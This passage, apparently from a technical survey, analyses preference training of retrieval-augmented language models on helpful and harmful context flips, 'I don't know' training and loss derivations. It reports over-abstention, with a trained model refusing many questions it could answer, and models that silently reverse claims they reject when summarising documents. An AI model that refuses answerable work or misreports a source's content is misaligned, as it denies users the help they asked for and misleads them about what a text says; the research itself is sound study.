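The paper gives slightly higher scores for the full system elsewhere, 85.80 on IU-Xray and 87.18 on FairVLMed.

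The table overstates the pairs' effect because its baseline has no retrieval. Without any preference training, retrieval raised the IU-Xray score to 77.12, and a filter that drops reports after a sharp fall in similarity raised it to 79.56. If the trained models used the same retrieval and filter, harmful flips alone added 1.7 points, helpful flips 0.7 and image swaps 0.6, while all three together added 6.0.

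Harmful flips were the most useful single kind on both datasets, which does not fit the worry that they teach a model to ignore its context. A model that ignored the reports entirely should have scored close to 69 on IU-Xray, unless training had also made it much better at reading X-rays. Testing the trained model without reports would have distinguished between these explanations, but the paper does not include that test. The model could also have used good reports less often but resisted bad ones more, and this smaller loss might not show in the mean score.

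Combining helpful and harmful flips gave the best result of any two-part mixture. (According to the paper's text, the best was image swaps with harmful flips, but this contradicts its table.) On IU-Xray, the combination gained 4.1 points over retrieval with the filter, while the separate gains add up to only 2.5. One would expect this if each kind of flip prevented a shortcut that the other did not. On FairVLMed, the combined gain of 8.2 points was close to the sum of the separate gains, 7.9. Some of the benefit may come from having more pairs, since the mixtures contained more data and were not compared with single types at equal size. In radiology, helpful and harmful flips together came to 3,224 pairs, against 1,235 for harmful flips alone.

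### A theorem about the weight of the context

Xia and colleagues also prove a theorem about training on helpful and harmful flips together. It uses a measure they call the weight of the context:

$$
\text{wt}(x_r, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_r} \log \pi(y \mid x)\right)^2\right]
$$

Here *x* is the whole prompt, *x<sub>r</sub>* is the retrieved context within it, and *y* is an answer drawn from the model π. The weight is large when a small change in the context causes a large change in the log-probabilities of the model's answers. In a simple linear model with normally distributed noise, the weight equals the squared coefficient on the context.

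According to the theorem, training increases the weight of context that leads to the right answer and reduces the weight of context that leads to a wrong one. The proof needs three main assumptions:

- The starting model gives useful context a weight below one threshold and misleading context a weight above another.
- The model is flexible enough for training to reach the best possible solution of the loss.
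- Small changes in the context cause only limited changes in the answer probabilities.

The theorem depends largely on its thresholds, which come from rearranging the inequality that the proof needs. It therefore describes conditions under which the weights move in the right direction, but Xia and colleagues do not check whether LLaVA-Med-1.5 meets them. The result also doesn't explain how a model would recognise a misleading report in a new prompt. Because the weight is a square, it measures how strongly the context affects the answer but not in which direction, so a model that always contradicted its reports would give them a large weight.

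Fully minimising the loss may not even be desirable. The paper's linear example shows that full optimisation changes a coefficient by the difference between its values in the preferred and dispreferred answers, divided by DPO's constant β. Suppose the coefficient on some input starts at 0.2 and is 0.5 in the preferred answers and 0.4 in the dispreferred ones. With β at 0.1, full optimisation adds (0.5 − 0.4)/0.1 = 1 and brings the coefficient to 1.2. The trained model would then depend on that input more than twice as strongly as the preferred answers do. Training usually stops well before this point, which limits the overshoot but also means that the theorem's assumptions no longer hold.

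### Removing one source at a time

Many systems retrieve from several sources, and one may help on a question where another misleads. In *HeteroRAG*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025) retrieve reports on similar images, along with documents from research articles, Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and a database of medical terms. They test Lingshu-7B, an open medical model that takes images and text, on each question with both the reports and the documents in the prompt, then with only the documents, only the reports, and neither.

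The model's answer after each removal is compared with its answer to the full prompt. If the model is right with the full prompt and wrong after the removal, the removed source helped, and the result is a helpful-flip pair. If it is wrong with the full prompt and right after the removal, the result is a harmful-flip pair. The following invented case, in which the correct answer is "No", shows what the extra comparisons can find.

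| Sources in the prompt | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and documents | Yes | Starting point |
| Documents only | No | Harmful-flip pair |
| Reports only | Yes | No pair |
| Neither | Yes | No pair |

The procedure in *RULE* would compare only the first and last rows and drop the question, because the model is wrong in both. Removing only the reports shows that the model answers correctly with the documents and that adding the reports makes it answer incorrectly.

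However, the resulting pair does not show which source caused the error. The prompt contains all the sources and "No" is preferred to "Yes", so the pair would be identical if the documents had caused the error. If removing the reports and removing everything both restored the right answer, the procedure would produce the same pair twice. On yes-or-no questions, the extra comparisons therefore affect which questions enter the dataset and how often, but the model must still learn from many examples which source to discount.

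Chen and colleagues also include image-swap pairs, which use the least similar real image of the same type. Their algorithm requires the model to answer wrongly when it sees the unrelated image without retrieved material, which removes most answers given out of habit.

Their ablation covers each kind of pair and uses three measures: how often the model is still right after an image swap, how well it uses helpful sources, and how often retrieval turns a right answer wrong. They report that each kind of pair improved its target measure and the full mixture improved all three. The result for helpful sources is hard to interpret because they define that measure as the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects, but treat a lower value as better. They probably meant the share that retrieval fails to correct.

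A separate test better shows whether the model had learned to ignore its context. Without retrieval, the trained model scored within 0.6 points of the original on all three test sets. With retrieval, it gained 5 to 23 points, so it was still using the retrieved material. The test doesn't show how much of that gain came from the preference pairs and how much from the search system, which the researchers had also improved.

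Chen and colleagues had Lingshu-32B, a larger model from the same family, sort the many remaining errors by cause. In 63 percent of them, the image and the retrieved text both contained clear evidence, but the smaller model failed to combine them or was misled. In another 29 percent, the retrieved material lacked the evidence for the right answer. These proportions depend on the larger model's judgement, but the second group points to a problem, missing evidence, that neither kind of flip addresses.

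### When neither source has the answer

If the model does not know the answer and the documents do not contain it, the best response is usually to say "I don't know". If the preferred response in every training pair is a definite answer, the model learns to guess instead. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun and colleagues train models to say "I don't know" in these cases and to answer in all others.

They sort questions into four groups by whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it. They count the model as knowing an answer if all ten of its samples without context are correct. GPT-4o judges whether the passages state or directly imply the answer. On 100 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a simple text match.

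| Model knows | Passages contain it | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reference answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Reference answer | Wrong answer given with the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | Reference answer | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; the reference answer |

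The last row is unusual because it penalises the correct answer. Sun and colleagues argue that a model with no evidence could produce that answer only by guessing, and that rewarding it would encourage more guesses. This argument holds only if the model can't reliably answer without the passages. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, a question that the model answers correctly 90 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of counting as unknown, and if the passages also lack the answer, training penalises the model's correct answer.

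The main experiment started from RAAT, a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant and false passages. RAAT did not decline to answer any of the 3,000 test questions, about a third of which belonged to the last group. Sun and colleagues varied the share of training questions from that group. The table shows their percentages as outcomes per 100 test questions.

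| Training questions with "I don't know" preferred | Correct answers | Answers scored as wrong | Justified "I don't know" | Unjustified "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT before this training | 46.2 | 53.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 46.9 | 34.5 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 41.9 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 13.8 |
| 90% | 28.6 | 24.3 | 22.5 | 24.6 |

The study's main result uses the 70 percent version. Training raised the model's overall accuracy, which counts justified refusals as correct, from 46.2 to 64.1 percent. But the trained model refused 36 of every 100 questions, and it could have answered 13.8 of those from its own knowledge or the passages. It also gave fewer correct answers than before training.

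The 50 percent version reached an accuracy of 61.6 percent with no loss of correct answers. Moving from 50 to 70 percent removes 12.4 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 5.0 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 40 percent as much harm as a correct one does good. That is likely in medicine but less so in a trivia game. At 90 percent the model gives fewer correct answers and slightly more wrong ones than at 70, so the 70 percent version is better however much harm a wrong answer does.

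These figures somewhat favor refusal because the scoring counts any answer to a question in the last group as wrong, even if it matches the reference. The 70 percent row is also identical to the main result, which suggests that the researchers compared the settings on the same questions they used for the final test.

Over-abstention was worse on unfamiliar questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, RAAT correctly answered 44.3 percent of the answerable questions. After *Divide-Then-Align* training on the original three datasets, this fell to 30.4 percent, but it rose to 52.0 percent when the training questions came from HotpotQA instead. The model had learned when to refuse partly from the kind of question it saw in training.

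The dispreferred answers helped limit unnecessary refusals. Without the DPO part of the loss, the model learned mainly from the preferred answers and got only 38.8 percent of answerable questions right, compared with 63.7 percent for the full method. It refused far too often, presumably because no example marked "I don't know" as a mistake. A simpler alternative, SFT on the same data with three worked examples in the prompt, came fairly close to the full method, with an overall accuracy of 59.7 percent.

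Sorting by both the passages and the model's knowledge was also important. When the researchers used only the passages to decide whether "I don't know" was the preferred answer, accuracy was 58.9 percent. When they used only the model's knowledge, it was 45.8 percent, slightly below RAAT's score before training.

Sun and colleagues also repeated the training, leaving out one group of questions each time. This tests the effect of one-sided data more directly than the *MMed-RAG* ablation does, because they scored the two uses of knowledge separately.

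| Training data | Correct when only the model knows | Correct when only the passages contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAAT before this training | 76.3% | 61.7% |
| All four groups | 68.9% | 52.8% |
| Without questions only the passages can answer | 72.1% | 45.6% |
| Without questions only the model can answer | 47.9% | 44.5% |
| Without questions neither can answer | 84.5% | 64.0% |

Leaving out the questions on which context helps made the model worse at using context, as the invented example predicts. Its score on those questions fell by 7.2 points, from 52.8 to 45.6 percent. The model refused about as often as before, on roughly 36 percent of questions, so extra caution does not explain the fall. It gained 3.2 points on questions it could answer only from its own knowledge. If the test sample has the same mix as the full datasets, that gain is about 7 questions out of 217, and the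 loss is about 94 out of 1,309. The study ran each experiment once, so the gain could easily be due to chance, but the loss is harder to explain that way.

Training without the questions that neither memory nor context can answer gave the best scores in both columns, higher even than RAAT's. Pairs that favour memory in some cases and context in others can therefore improve the use of both. The full version scored below RAAT because it also taught the model to refuse, but without that training the model never refused.

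## Writing the errors instead of mining them

Mining finds only the errors a model makes with the documents a search returns. A developer can instead take a question, write a document that contradicts the model's answer, and write the wrong answer too. This works even for a model that seldom errs, and it lets the developer choose how many pairs of each kind to make. Zhang and colleagues use this method in *KnowPO*, writing training data that teaches a model both to follow a document that answers the question and to disregard documents that don't.

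### Making a conflict to order

The construction has five steps.

1. Record the model's own answer. The researchers ask each question without documents and tell the model to reply "I don't know" if it is unsure.
2. Choose an answer that contradicts it. This can be the reference answer, if the model got the question wrong, or a plausible false answer from GPT-4. One example in GPT-4's prompt gives Lyon as a false answer for the capital of France.
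3. Build a conflicting context of four documents. One contains the contradicting answer. If that answer is false, the researchers substitute it wherever the document had the true one. Another document covers the same topic without answering the question, and the remaining two cover other topics.
4. Build an irrelevant context of four documents, none of which answers the question. Two are on related topics and two are random picks.
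5. Write the wrong answers. For the error of misusing the context, GPT-4 picks a plausible but wrong answer out of the documents. For the error of ignoring the context, the researchers reuse the model's answer from step 1.

The questions and documents come from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which people marked whether each Wikipedia passage answers each question. The training set has 11,000 conflicting contexts and 7,700 irrelevant ones.

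In the paper's example, the question is who the Democratic candidate was in the 2024 US presidential election, and the model answers Joe Biden. In the conflicting context, Biden has left the race, Kamala Harris is the presumed nominee, and Mark Kelly is a possible running mate. The irrelevant context is about how Hubert Humphrey replaced Lyndon Johnson as the candidate in 1968.

| Context | Error | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
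|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Ignoring the documents | Harris | Biden |
| Conflicting | Taking the wrong name from them | Harris | Kelly |
| Irrelevant | Taking any name from them | Biden | Humphrey |

The preferred answer in the last row is false, since Harris was the nominee, but this is deliberate. When no document answers the question, *KnowPO* trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the documents, even if that answer is wrong.

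### What the pairs reward

The preferred answer can also be false when a document does answer the question, because GPT-4 made up some of the contradicting answers.

| Model's own answer | Answer in the documents | Preferred answer | What the pair rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The reference answer | The document's | A helpful flip |
| Right | A false answer | The document's | A harmful flip |
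| Wrong | A different false answer | The document's | Exchanging one error for another |
| Right | None | The model's own | Resisting a harmful flip |
| Wrong | None | The model's own | Keeping an error |

The second row is the exact reverse of a pair from *RULE*, which would prefer the model's right answer to the document's false one.

A good argument for this design is that a model usually can't tell from the prompt whether a document is true, but it can tell whether the document answers the question. *KnowPO* therefore teaches a rule that the model can apply to a new prompt. But the rule doesn't protect against a relevant document with a false answer, such as the page shown to GPT-4o that listed a 45 mg dose of olanzapine.

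Zhang and colleagues measure the two halves of the rule separately. Adherence is the share of answers that match the document when the context is conflicting. Robustness is the share that match the model's own earlier answer when the context is irrelevant.

Robustness measures how often a model gives the same answer with irrelevant documents as without them, whether or not that answer is right. A model with a robustness of 40 percent may have kept 40 right answers in every hundred or 40 wrong ones. Even a perfect score would mean only that the model was as accurate with the irrelevant documents as without them. A model can also change its answer by chance, and the paper does not report how often each model repeats its answer when asked twice without documents, so the highest score one could reasonably expect is unknown.

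### How much the preference pairs added

Training consists of SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO on the pairs. The table gives percentages for the SQuAD 2.0 test questions. The second row shows KAFT, a fine-tuning method that was the strongest of the existing methods compared.

| Training | Baichuan2-7B adherence | Baichuan2-7B robustness | Llama2-13B adherence | Llama2-13B robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
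| None | 43.51 | 9.80 | 52.71 | 11.95 |
| KAFT | 58.83 | 21.43 | 65.73 | 34.34 |
| SFT only | 71.09 | 36.50 | 75.96 | 42.87 |
| DPO only | 69.39 | 37.50 | 74.73 | 42.86 |
| SFT, then DPO | 80.64 | 38.77 | 76.11 | 44.64 |
| SFT, then DPO, lengths not matched | 54.45 | 43.45 | 61.36 | 50.30 |

Full training nearly doubled Baichuan2-7B's adherence and quadrupled its robustness. The trained model still changed its answer in 61 percent of cases when given four irrelevant documents.

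SFT produced most of the improvement. Averaged over both models and three test sets (SQuAD 2.0, RGB and KNOT), it raised adherence by 24 points and robustness by 20. Adding DPO raised them by a further 5 and 3 points. On SQuAD 2.0, almost all of the extra adherence was in Baichuan2-7B, while Llama2-13B gained 0.2 points, which is within the reported error. DPO alone beat SFT alone in only seven of twelve comparisons, though Zhang and colleagues write that it slightly outperformed SFT.

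The abstract's claim of a 37 percent improvement over earlier methods matches the largest of the six relative gains in adherence over the best earlier method. That gain was for Baichuan2-7B on SQuAD 2.0, where adherence rose from 58.83 with KAFT to 80.64, or 22 points. For Llama2-13B on the same questions, the gain was 16 percent, or 10 points.

Before training, Baichuan2-7B was less likely to follow a document the more confident it was in its own answer. Training weakened this link considerably. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success, and it is one if the documents are right. But if the documents may be wrong, the model's confidence is one of the few signs that it should keep its answer, and training makes the model rely on that sign less.

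The other check tested whether the models had absorbed the false answers in the training documents. When asked again without documents, Baichuan2-7B gave the contradicting answer to 4.7 percent of questions and Llama2-13B to 4.3 percent. These shares should have been close to zero before training, since each contradicting answer had to differ from the model's own. Some of the change may be due to chance, and some of the contradicting answers were true, but the paper's conclusion that the models retained virtually nothing is still a little too strong.

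### Matching lengths and choosing a ratio

This kind of training can easily go wrong, as the last row of the results table shows. In the first version of the data, answers from the model's own knowledge tended to be long and answers from the documents short. Training on this version moved both models towards ignoring their documents. Adherence ended below the level reached with SFT alone on all three test sets, while robustness rose.

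Length matters in DPO because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words and parts of words). If training raises each token of a 30-token answer by 0.1 nats, the whole answer gains 3 nats. A five-token answer would need 0.6 nats per token to gain as much. When the preferred answers are mostly the longer ones, the model can lower the loss by learning to write longer answers. Zhang and colleagues think this happened here, and that the longer style also led the model to give its own answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pairs that penalise ignoring a document should favour the shorter answer.

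They evened out the lengths by rewriting every answer in a standard form. An answer taken from the documents begins "Based on supplemental knowledge and my own understanding", and an answer from memory begins "Supplemental knowledge does not answer this question". This also trains the model to open each answer by stating whether the documents are useful. In the Harris and Biden pair, for instance, the preferred and dispreferred answers now differ from the first word. Part of the 26-point difference in Baichuan2-7B's adherence could therefore come from this opening judgement rather than from the change in length.

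The proportion of pairs also matters, as the results on helpful and harmful flips would suggest. Using Baichuan2-7B, Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of pairs that penalise ignoring a useful document to pairs that penalise using an irrelevant one, trying values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5. As the ratio rose, adherence increased and robustness fell. Increases above 1 improved adherence less and reduced robustness more than increases below 1, so they used equal numbers of each.

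Equal numbers of the two errors are a sensible default, but they are best only if the errors are equally common and equally harmful. A company whose search tool nearly always finds the right page should accept somewhat less robustness for more adherence. The comparison of ratios also used the same SQuAD 2.0 questions as the main results, so the chosen ratio may suit those questions better than others.

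### Always preferring the document

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drops the balance and always uses the answer the context supports as the preferred one, even when the context is false and the model would have answered correctly without it.

Context-DPO takes its training data from ConFiQA, a benchmark introduced in the same paper. The benchmark is built from facts about the subjects of popular Wikipedia pages, which most models know well. GPT-4 writes a description of about 100 words that includes the true fact, and a program then replaces the key name with another of the same type. ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions each. Questions in the first set require a single fact, which is false in the context. Those in the second require a chain of two to four facts, one of them altered, and those in the third require a similar chain with every fact altered.

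One question from the third set asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the altered context, Moore is an American and Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The preferred answer derives Komšić from these false facts, and the dispreferred one derives Charles III from the true facts. Both answers come from fixed sentence templates, so no model wrote them.

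The table gives the share of answers that followed the altered document. The prompting method presents the passage as something "Bob said" and the question as one about Bob's opinion.

| Model | Untrained, one fact | Prompting, one fact | SFT, one fact | Context-DPO, one fact | Untrained, all facts altered | Context-DPO, all facts altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 38.8% | 52.7% |
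| Llama3-8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 21.7% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 14.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 10.0% | 54.9% |

The gains of 31 to 50 points on the single-fact questions are large. The "280%" in the abstract is Qwen2-7B's average relative gain over the three sets, and it is so high in large part because the model started at only 10 percent on the hardest set.

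Bi and colleagues' conclusion from the SFT column, that SFT fails to teach this behaviour, is harder to accept. Their SFT models hardly changed, which looks like a result of too little training rather than a limit of the method. On the single-fact questions, at most 0.5 percent of answers matched the expected text exactly, so the models had apparently not even picked up the style of the training answers. In *KnowPO*, SFT raised adherence by 11 to 38 points. *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a few thousand synthetic examples and no dispreferred answers, and raised an open 7-billion-parameter model's score from 28 to 89 on a test of following counterfactual edits.

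Other researchers retrained *Context-DPO* on ConFiQA as a baseline for their own method in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025). On the single-fact questions, exact matches rose from 49.0 to 76.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.0 to 52.7 percent for Mistral-7B, but fell from 64.2 to 63.9 percent for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's scores on the other four tests also moved by 0.2 points or less, which suggests this training run had almost no effect. A reinforcement learning method trained on the same data brought Qwen3-8B to 86.5 percent, so the model could learn the behaviour. DPO on written pairs can work very well, but evidently not with every model and choice of settings.

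Word substitution also leaves traces in the text. In one published example, a program changed India to the United States in a description of the film *Gully Boy*. The altered text includes "American Hindi-language musical drama film" and "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", the latter probably because the program treated the word "in" as an abbreviation for India. A model could learn to use such broken sentences to detect errors, but they would not appear in real documents that contain errors.

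### When the document should win

In the X-ray example, this training would teach the model to prefer "Yes" whenever a retrieved report mentions a nodule, even if the X-ray is clear. Whether that is a fault depends on what the user asks for.

In some tasks, a model's output should depend only on the document. A summary should report the article's claims, and a list of symptoms extracted from a clinical note should match what the patient reported, even if it conflicts with medical knowledge. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 67 percent of the claims it rejected, 32 points lower than for the claims it accepted. The gap was 7 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of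 Llama-3.1 and 26 points for the 70-billion version.

Bi and colleagues had found a similar trend in 2024. Llama2-7B followed ConFiQA's altered single-fact documents 61.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o only 12.1 percent. But in *ClashEval*, GPT-4o usually replaced a correct answer with a document's false one, so the ConFiQA result does not show that strong models generally resist false documents. ConFiQA uses very well-known facts, on which a model is likely to be confident, and its score also excludes any answer that mentions the original fact.

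Zahraei and colleagues trace much of the gap to DPO. In Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 4 points after SFT to 31 after DPO. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that reversed a claim without telling the reader rose from 6 to 47 percent. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data had marked faithful summaries of objectionable claims as dispreferred. If so, *Context-DPO* uses the same method to train the opposite behavior, faithfulness to the text, which is the right behavior for summaries and extraction.

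Preferring the document also makes sense when facts have changed since training, as with the 2024 nominee. Zhou and colleagues propose a general ranking, with the user's instructions above the context and the context above parametric knowledge. They acknowledge in a footnote that a model's own knowledge may be more reliable when the retrieved text is flawed, but assume that retrieved text is generally helpful, since otherwise there would be no need for RAG. That assumption justifies using retrieval, but not always following the retrieved text. In the invented example of 200 X-ray questions, retrieval helped overall, but following the reports selectively helped more.

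Bi and colleagues checked whether their models had kept their factual knowledge. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by at most 2.2 points. This shows that the models kept their knowledge, but the test included no documents in the prompt, so it doesn't show that a model would use that knowledge to reject a false document. The training discourages models from doing so.

### Invented errors and real ones

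Writing the data gives a developer control that mining can't. The developer knows the cause of each conflict, having put it there, and can pair the same question with different contexts. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) show why this pairing matters. They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer when the context is sufficient and to say "I don't know" when it isn't. In one version of the data, every sufficient context came with a question that required several facts, and every insufficient one with a question that required a single fact. Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge by the type of question. It answered 63 percent of the multi-fact questions that it should have declined and declined 62 percent of the single-fact questions that it should have answered. When each training question came with both a sufficient and an insufficient context, these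 error rates were 18 and 8 percent.

A developer who writes the errors gives up the assurance that the model makes the errors it is being trained to avoid. Nobody checked whether Baichuan2-7B would ever have named Mark Kelly. *P²-DPO* (2026), a study of errors in image descriptions, argues that DPO's learning signal vanishes for answers that the starting model would almost never give. This is wrong about the start of training, when the loss gives every pair the same weight, but a problem does arise a little later. Suppose the model gives GPT-4's invented answer one time in a million. Training can make that answer another 15 nats less likely, which cuts the pair's loss by more than two-thirds with β at 0.1, and no user would notice. An error that the model makes 60 percent of the time can't become 15 nats less likely without a visible change in the model's answers.

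The choice of wrong answer may matter less than this suggests. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the preferred answers fixed and varied the quality of the dispreferred ones, which changed the results very little. Better preferred answers consistently helped. But the study trained models to give better replies in general, where almost any weaker reply can serve as a contrast. A harmful flip is a specific mistake, and a contrast with some other mistake may not correct it.

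*InCo-DPO* (2025) compared pairs from the model being trained with pairs from a much stronger one. The stronger model's pairs worked better for a base version of Mistral, which had not learned to follow instructions, but worse for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which had. The models in *KnowPO* and *Context-DPO* had all learned to follow instructions too. The result counts against written pairs, but not specifically against written errors, because the experiment replaced both answers in each pair.

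The issue nearly disappears on yes-or-no questions, because each has only one wrong answer, so a written error matches the one the model would make. The routes then differ only in which questions and documents they supply. For open answers, reusing an answer from a different prompt raises a further problem. Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) object in *RPO* that an answer the model gave without documents may be very unlikely once the documents are present, which can hold back training.

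A developer can also combine the two routes by writing the document and letting the model make the error. In the X-ray example, the developer would add a sentence about a nodule to a retrieved report, ask the question again, and keep the pair only if the answer changes from "No" to "Yes". The developer would then know what changed the answer, and the dispreferred answer would be one the model gave. This method requires one more model answer per question than writing everything, and it will yield few pairs if the altered reports rarely change the model's answer. The altered report must also read like a real one, or the model may learn only to detect the alteration.

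## The training loss and what each answer is conditioned on

The two answers in a harmful flip come from different prompts. In the X-ray example, the model answered "No" from the image and question alone, and "Yes" when the prompt also contained retrieved reports. The DPO loss compares how much training has changed the probability of each answer given its prompt. Anyone who trains on the pair therefore has to choose a prompt for each answer, and the choice affects what the model learns.

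| Prompt used in the loss | Harmful flip ("No" preferred) | Helpful flip ("Yes" preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| With the reports, for both answers | "No" gains on "Yes" when the reports are present | "Yes" gains on "No" when the reports are present |
| Without the reports, for both answers | Strengthens the "No" that the model already gives | Corrects the answer from the image alone |
| The prompt that produced each answer | Raises "No" without the reports, lowers "Yes" with them | Raises "Yes" with the reports, lowers "No" without them |

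Putting the reports in both prompts trains the model under the conditions in which it will be used. Leaving them out of both trains it further on reading X-rays but doesn't directly train it to handle reports.

Conditioning each answer on its own prompt works better for yes-or-no questions than for open ones. Suppose "No" already has a probability of 0.80 without the reports. Its log-probability can rise by at most 0.22 nats, so almost all of the fall in the loss must come from making "Yes" less likely with the reports. That is nearly enough on a yes-or-no question, because most of the probability that "Yes" loses goes to "No". On an open question, no part of the loss raises the probability of the right answer when the documents are present.

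### What the papers specify

In *RULE*, Xia and colleagues write the loss with a single symbol, *x*, as the prompt for both answers. Where they introduce the loss, *x* stands for the medical image, and the question and retrieved reports have their own symbols. Taken literally, the prompt would then include only the image. Earlier in the paper, *x* means the image and the question, which would match the middle row of the table. The notation is too loose to establish what the prompt contained, since the paper's algorithm also updates the reference model during training, which DPO keeps frozen. The guide to their released code names the DPO script and lists the contents of the data files (image path, question, answer and original report), but it does not specify the training prompt. The accuracy gains don't settle the question either, because a model that had only become better at reading X-rays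 would also have improved.

*MMed-RAG* gives several versions of what each answer is conditioned on. In the main loss, Xia and colleagues score the preferred answer with the ordinary input and the dispreferred answer with a noisy one. This suits the image-swap pairs, but the same formula is meant to cover the harmful and helpful flips, which have no noisy image. The algorithm stores those flips with only the image and the question. The theoretical section defines the input as the image, the question and the retrieved context, and uses it for both answers. This last version is the most plausible for the flips, because the paper's theorem is about how strongly the context affects the answer, which can't be measured if the prompt has no context.

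Only *HeteroRAG* states explicitly what each answer is conditioned on. Chen and colleagues store a separate prompt for each answer in a pair. For flips, the two prompts are identical and contain the image, the question and everything retrieved, even if the dispreferred answer came from a run with one source removed. For image swaps, the prompts differ only in the image.

### Why different prompts complicate the loss

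Yan and colleagues argue in *RPO* that DPO is poorly suited to retrieval whichever prompts the developer picks. They object to using different prompts because of how DPO is derived.

The derivation starts from a goal. The model should earn a high reward *r*(*x*, *y*) for its answers while staying close to the starting model. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the answers the trained model gives, and β sets the penalty on it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the model that best meets this goal, and rearranging its formula expresses the reward in terms of probabilities:

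$$
\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)
$$

*Z*(*x*) is a normalising term that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up a quantity over every possible answer, which is impractical for a language model. DPO avoids the problem because its loss uses only the difference between two rewards. If both answers have the same prompt, the two β log *Z*(*x*) terms are equal and cancel. If the preferred answer has the prompt *x* and the dispreferred answer has *x* plus the documents *D*, the difference still contains

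$$
\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log Z(x, D)
$$

To gauge the size of the leftover, suppose the right answer, "No", earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. "No" has a starting probability of 0.80 without the reports and 0.30 with them. Then *Z* is 0.80e<sup>10</sup> + 0.20 without the reports and 0.30e<sup>10</sup> + 0.70 with them, and the leftover is about 0.098. Changing either answer's log-probability by about one nat would have the same effect on the loss. A developer who ignored the leftover would be training on a slightly different target for each pair, and the loss would no longer follow from the stated goal, but it would still reward the right answer.

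The objection is mathematically correct, but it does not apply to pairs whose answers share a prompt. These include the flips in *HeteroRAG* and the pairs in *RPO* itself, where both answers have the documents in the prompt. The objection does apply to image swaps, because the two prompts contain different images. *MMed-RAG* and *HeteroRAG* both omit the extra terms and report that image-swap pairs improved their models.

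Cancelling the terms may have a drawback. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), a loss without *Z* does not push the model to keep its overall probabilities well calibrated, which would help explain why both answers in a pair often become less likely during DPO. The probability they lose goes to answers outside the training data. The paper proposes rewarding the model for conserving the total probability of the two answers, so that a gain for one comes from the other. This method would be most useful for harmful flips on open questions, where a model could stop giving the wrong answer without adopting the right one.

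### When the right answer starts out improbable

Yan and colleagues see a different problem if both answers are conditioned on a prompt that contains the documents. The model gave the right answer from memory, without the documents. Once the documents are in the prompt, that answer may be so improbable that training can't make the model choose it.

Suppose misleading documents support a wrong answer with a log-probability of −0.5 (61 percent), while the memory answer has a log-probability of −9 (about 1 in 8,000), a gap of 8.5 nats. Yan and colleagues assume that the KL penalty stops training from changing either log-probability by more than some small amount. If that amount is 3 nats, training can at best raise the memory answer to −6 and lower the wrong answer to −3.5, which leaves the wrong answer 12 times as likely. In general, the wrong answer remains more likely whenever the starting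 gap is more than twice the permitted change.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumed limit does not follow from the penalty. The penalty applies to an average over answers and puts no cap on any one of them. Dividing the formula for the best model by itself, once for each answer, gives

$$
\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}
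$$

With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 1 adds 10 nats in favour of the preferred answer. That overcomes the gap of 8.5 nats and leaves the memory answer 4.5 times as likely as the other. DPO does not fix the reward difference at 1. When a pair always carries the same label, any further increase in the difference lowers its loss.

The same reasoning answers another of their complaints, that the penalty keeps the model close to a starting point already biased towards the documents. When the model's memory is right, they would rather keep it close to the starting model's behaviour without documents. But the penalty is weak at the usual β. In the nodule example, raising the probability of "No" from 0.30 to 0.82 and lowering that of "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.08 gives a KL divergence of about 0.66. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.066, while the expected reward rises by 0.52.

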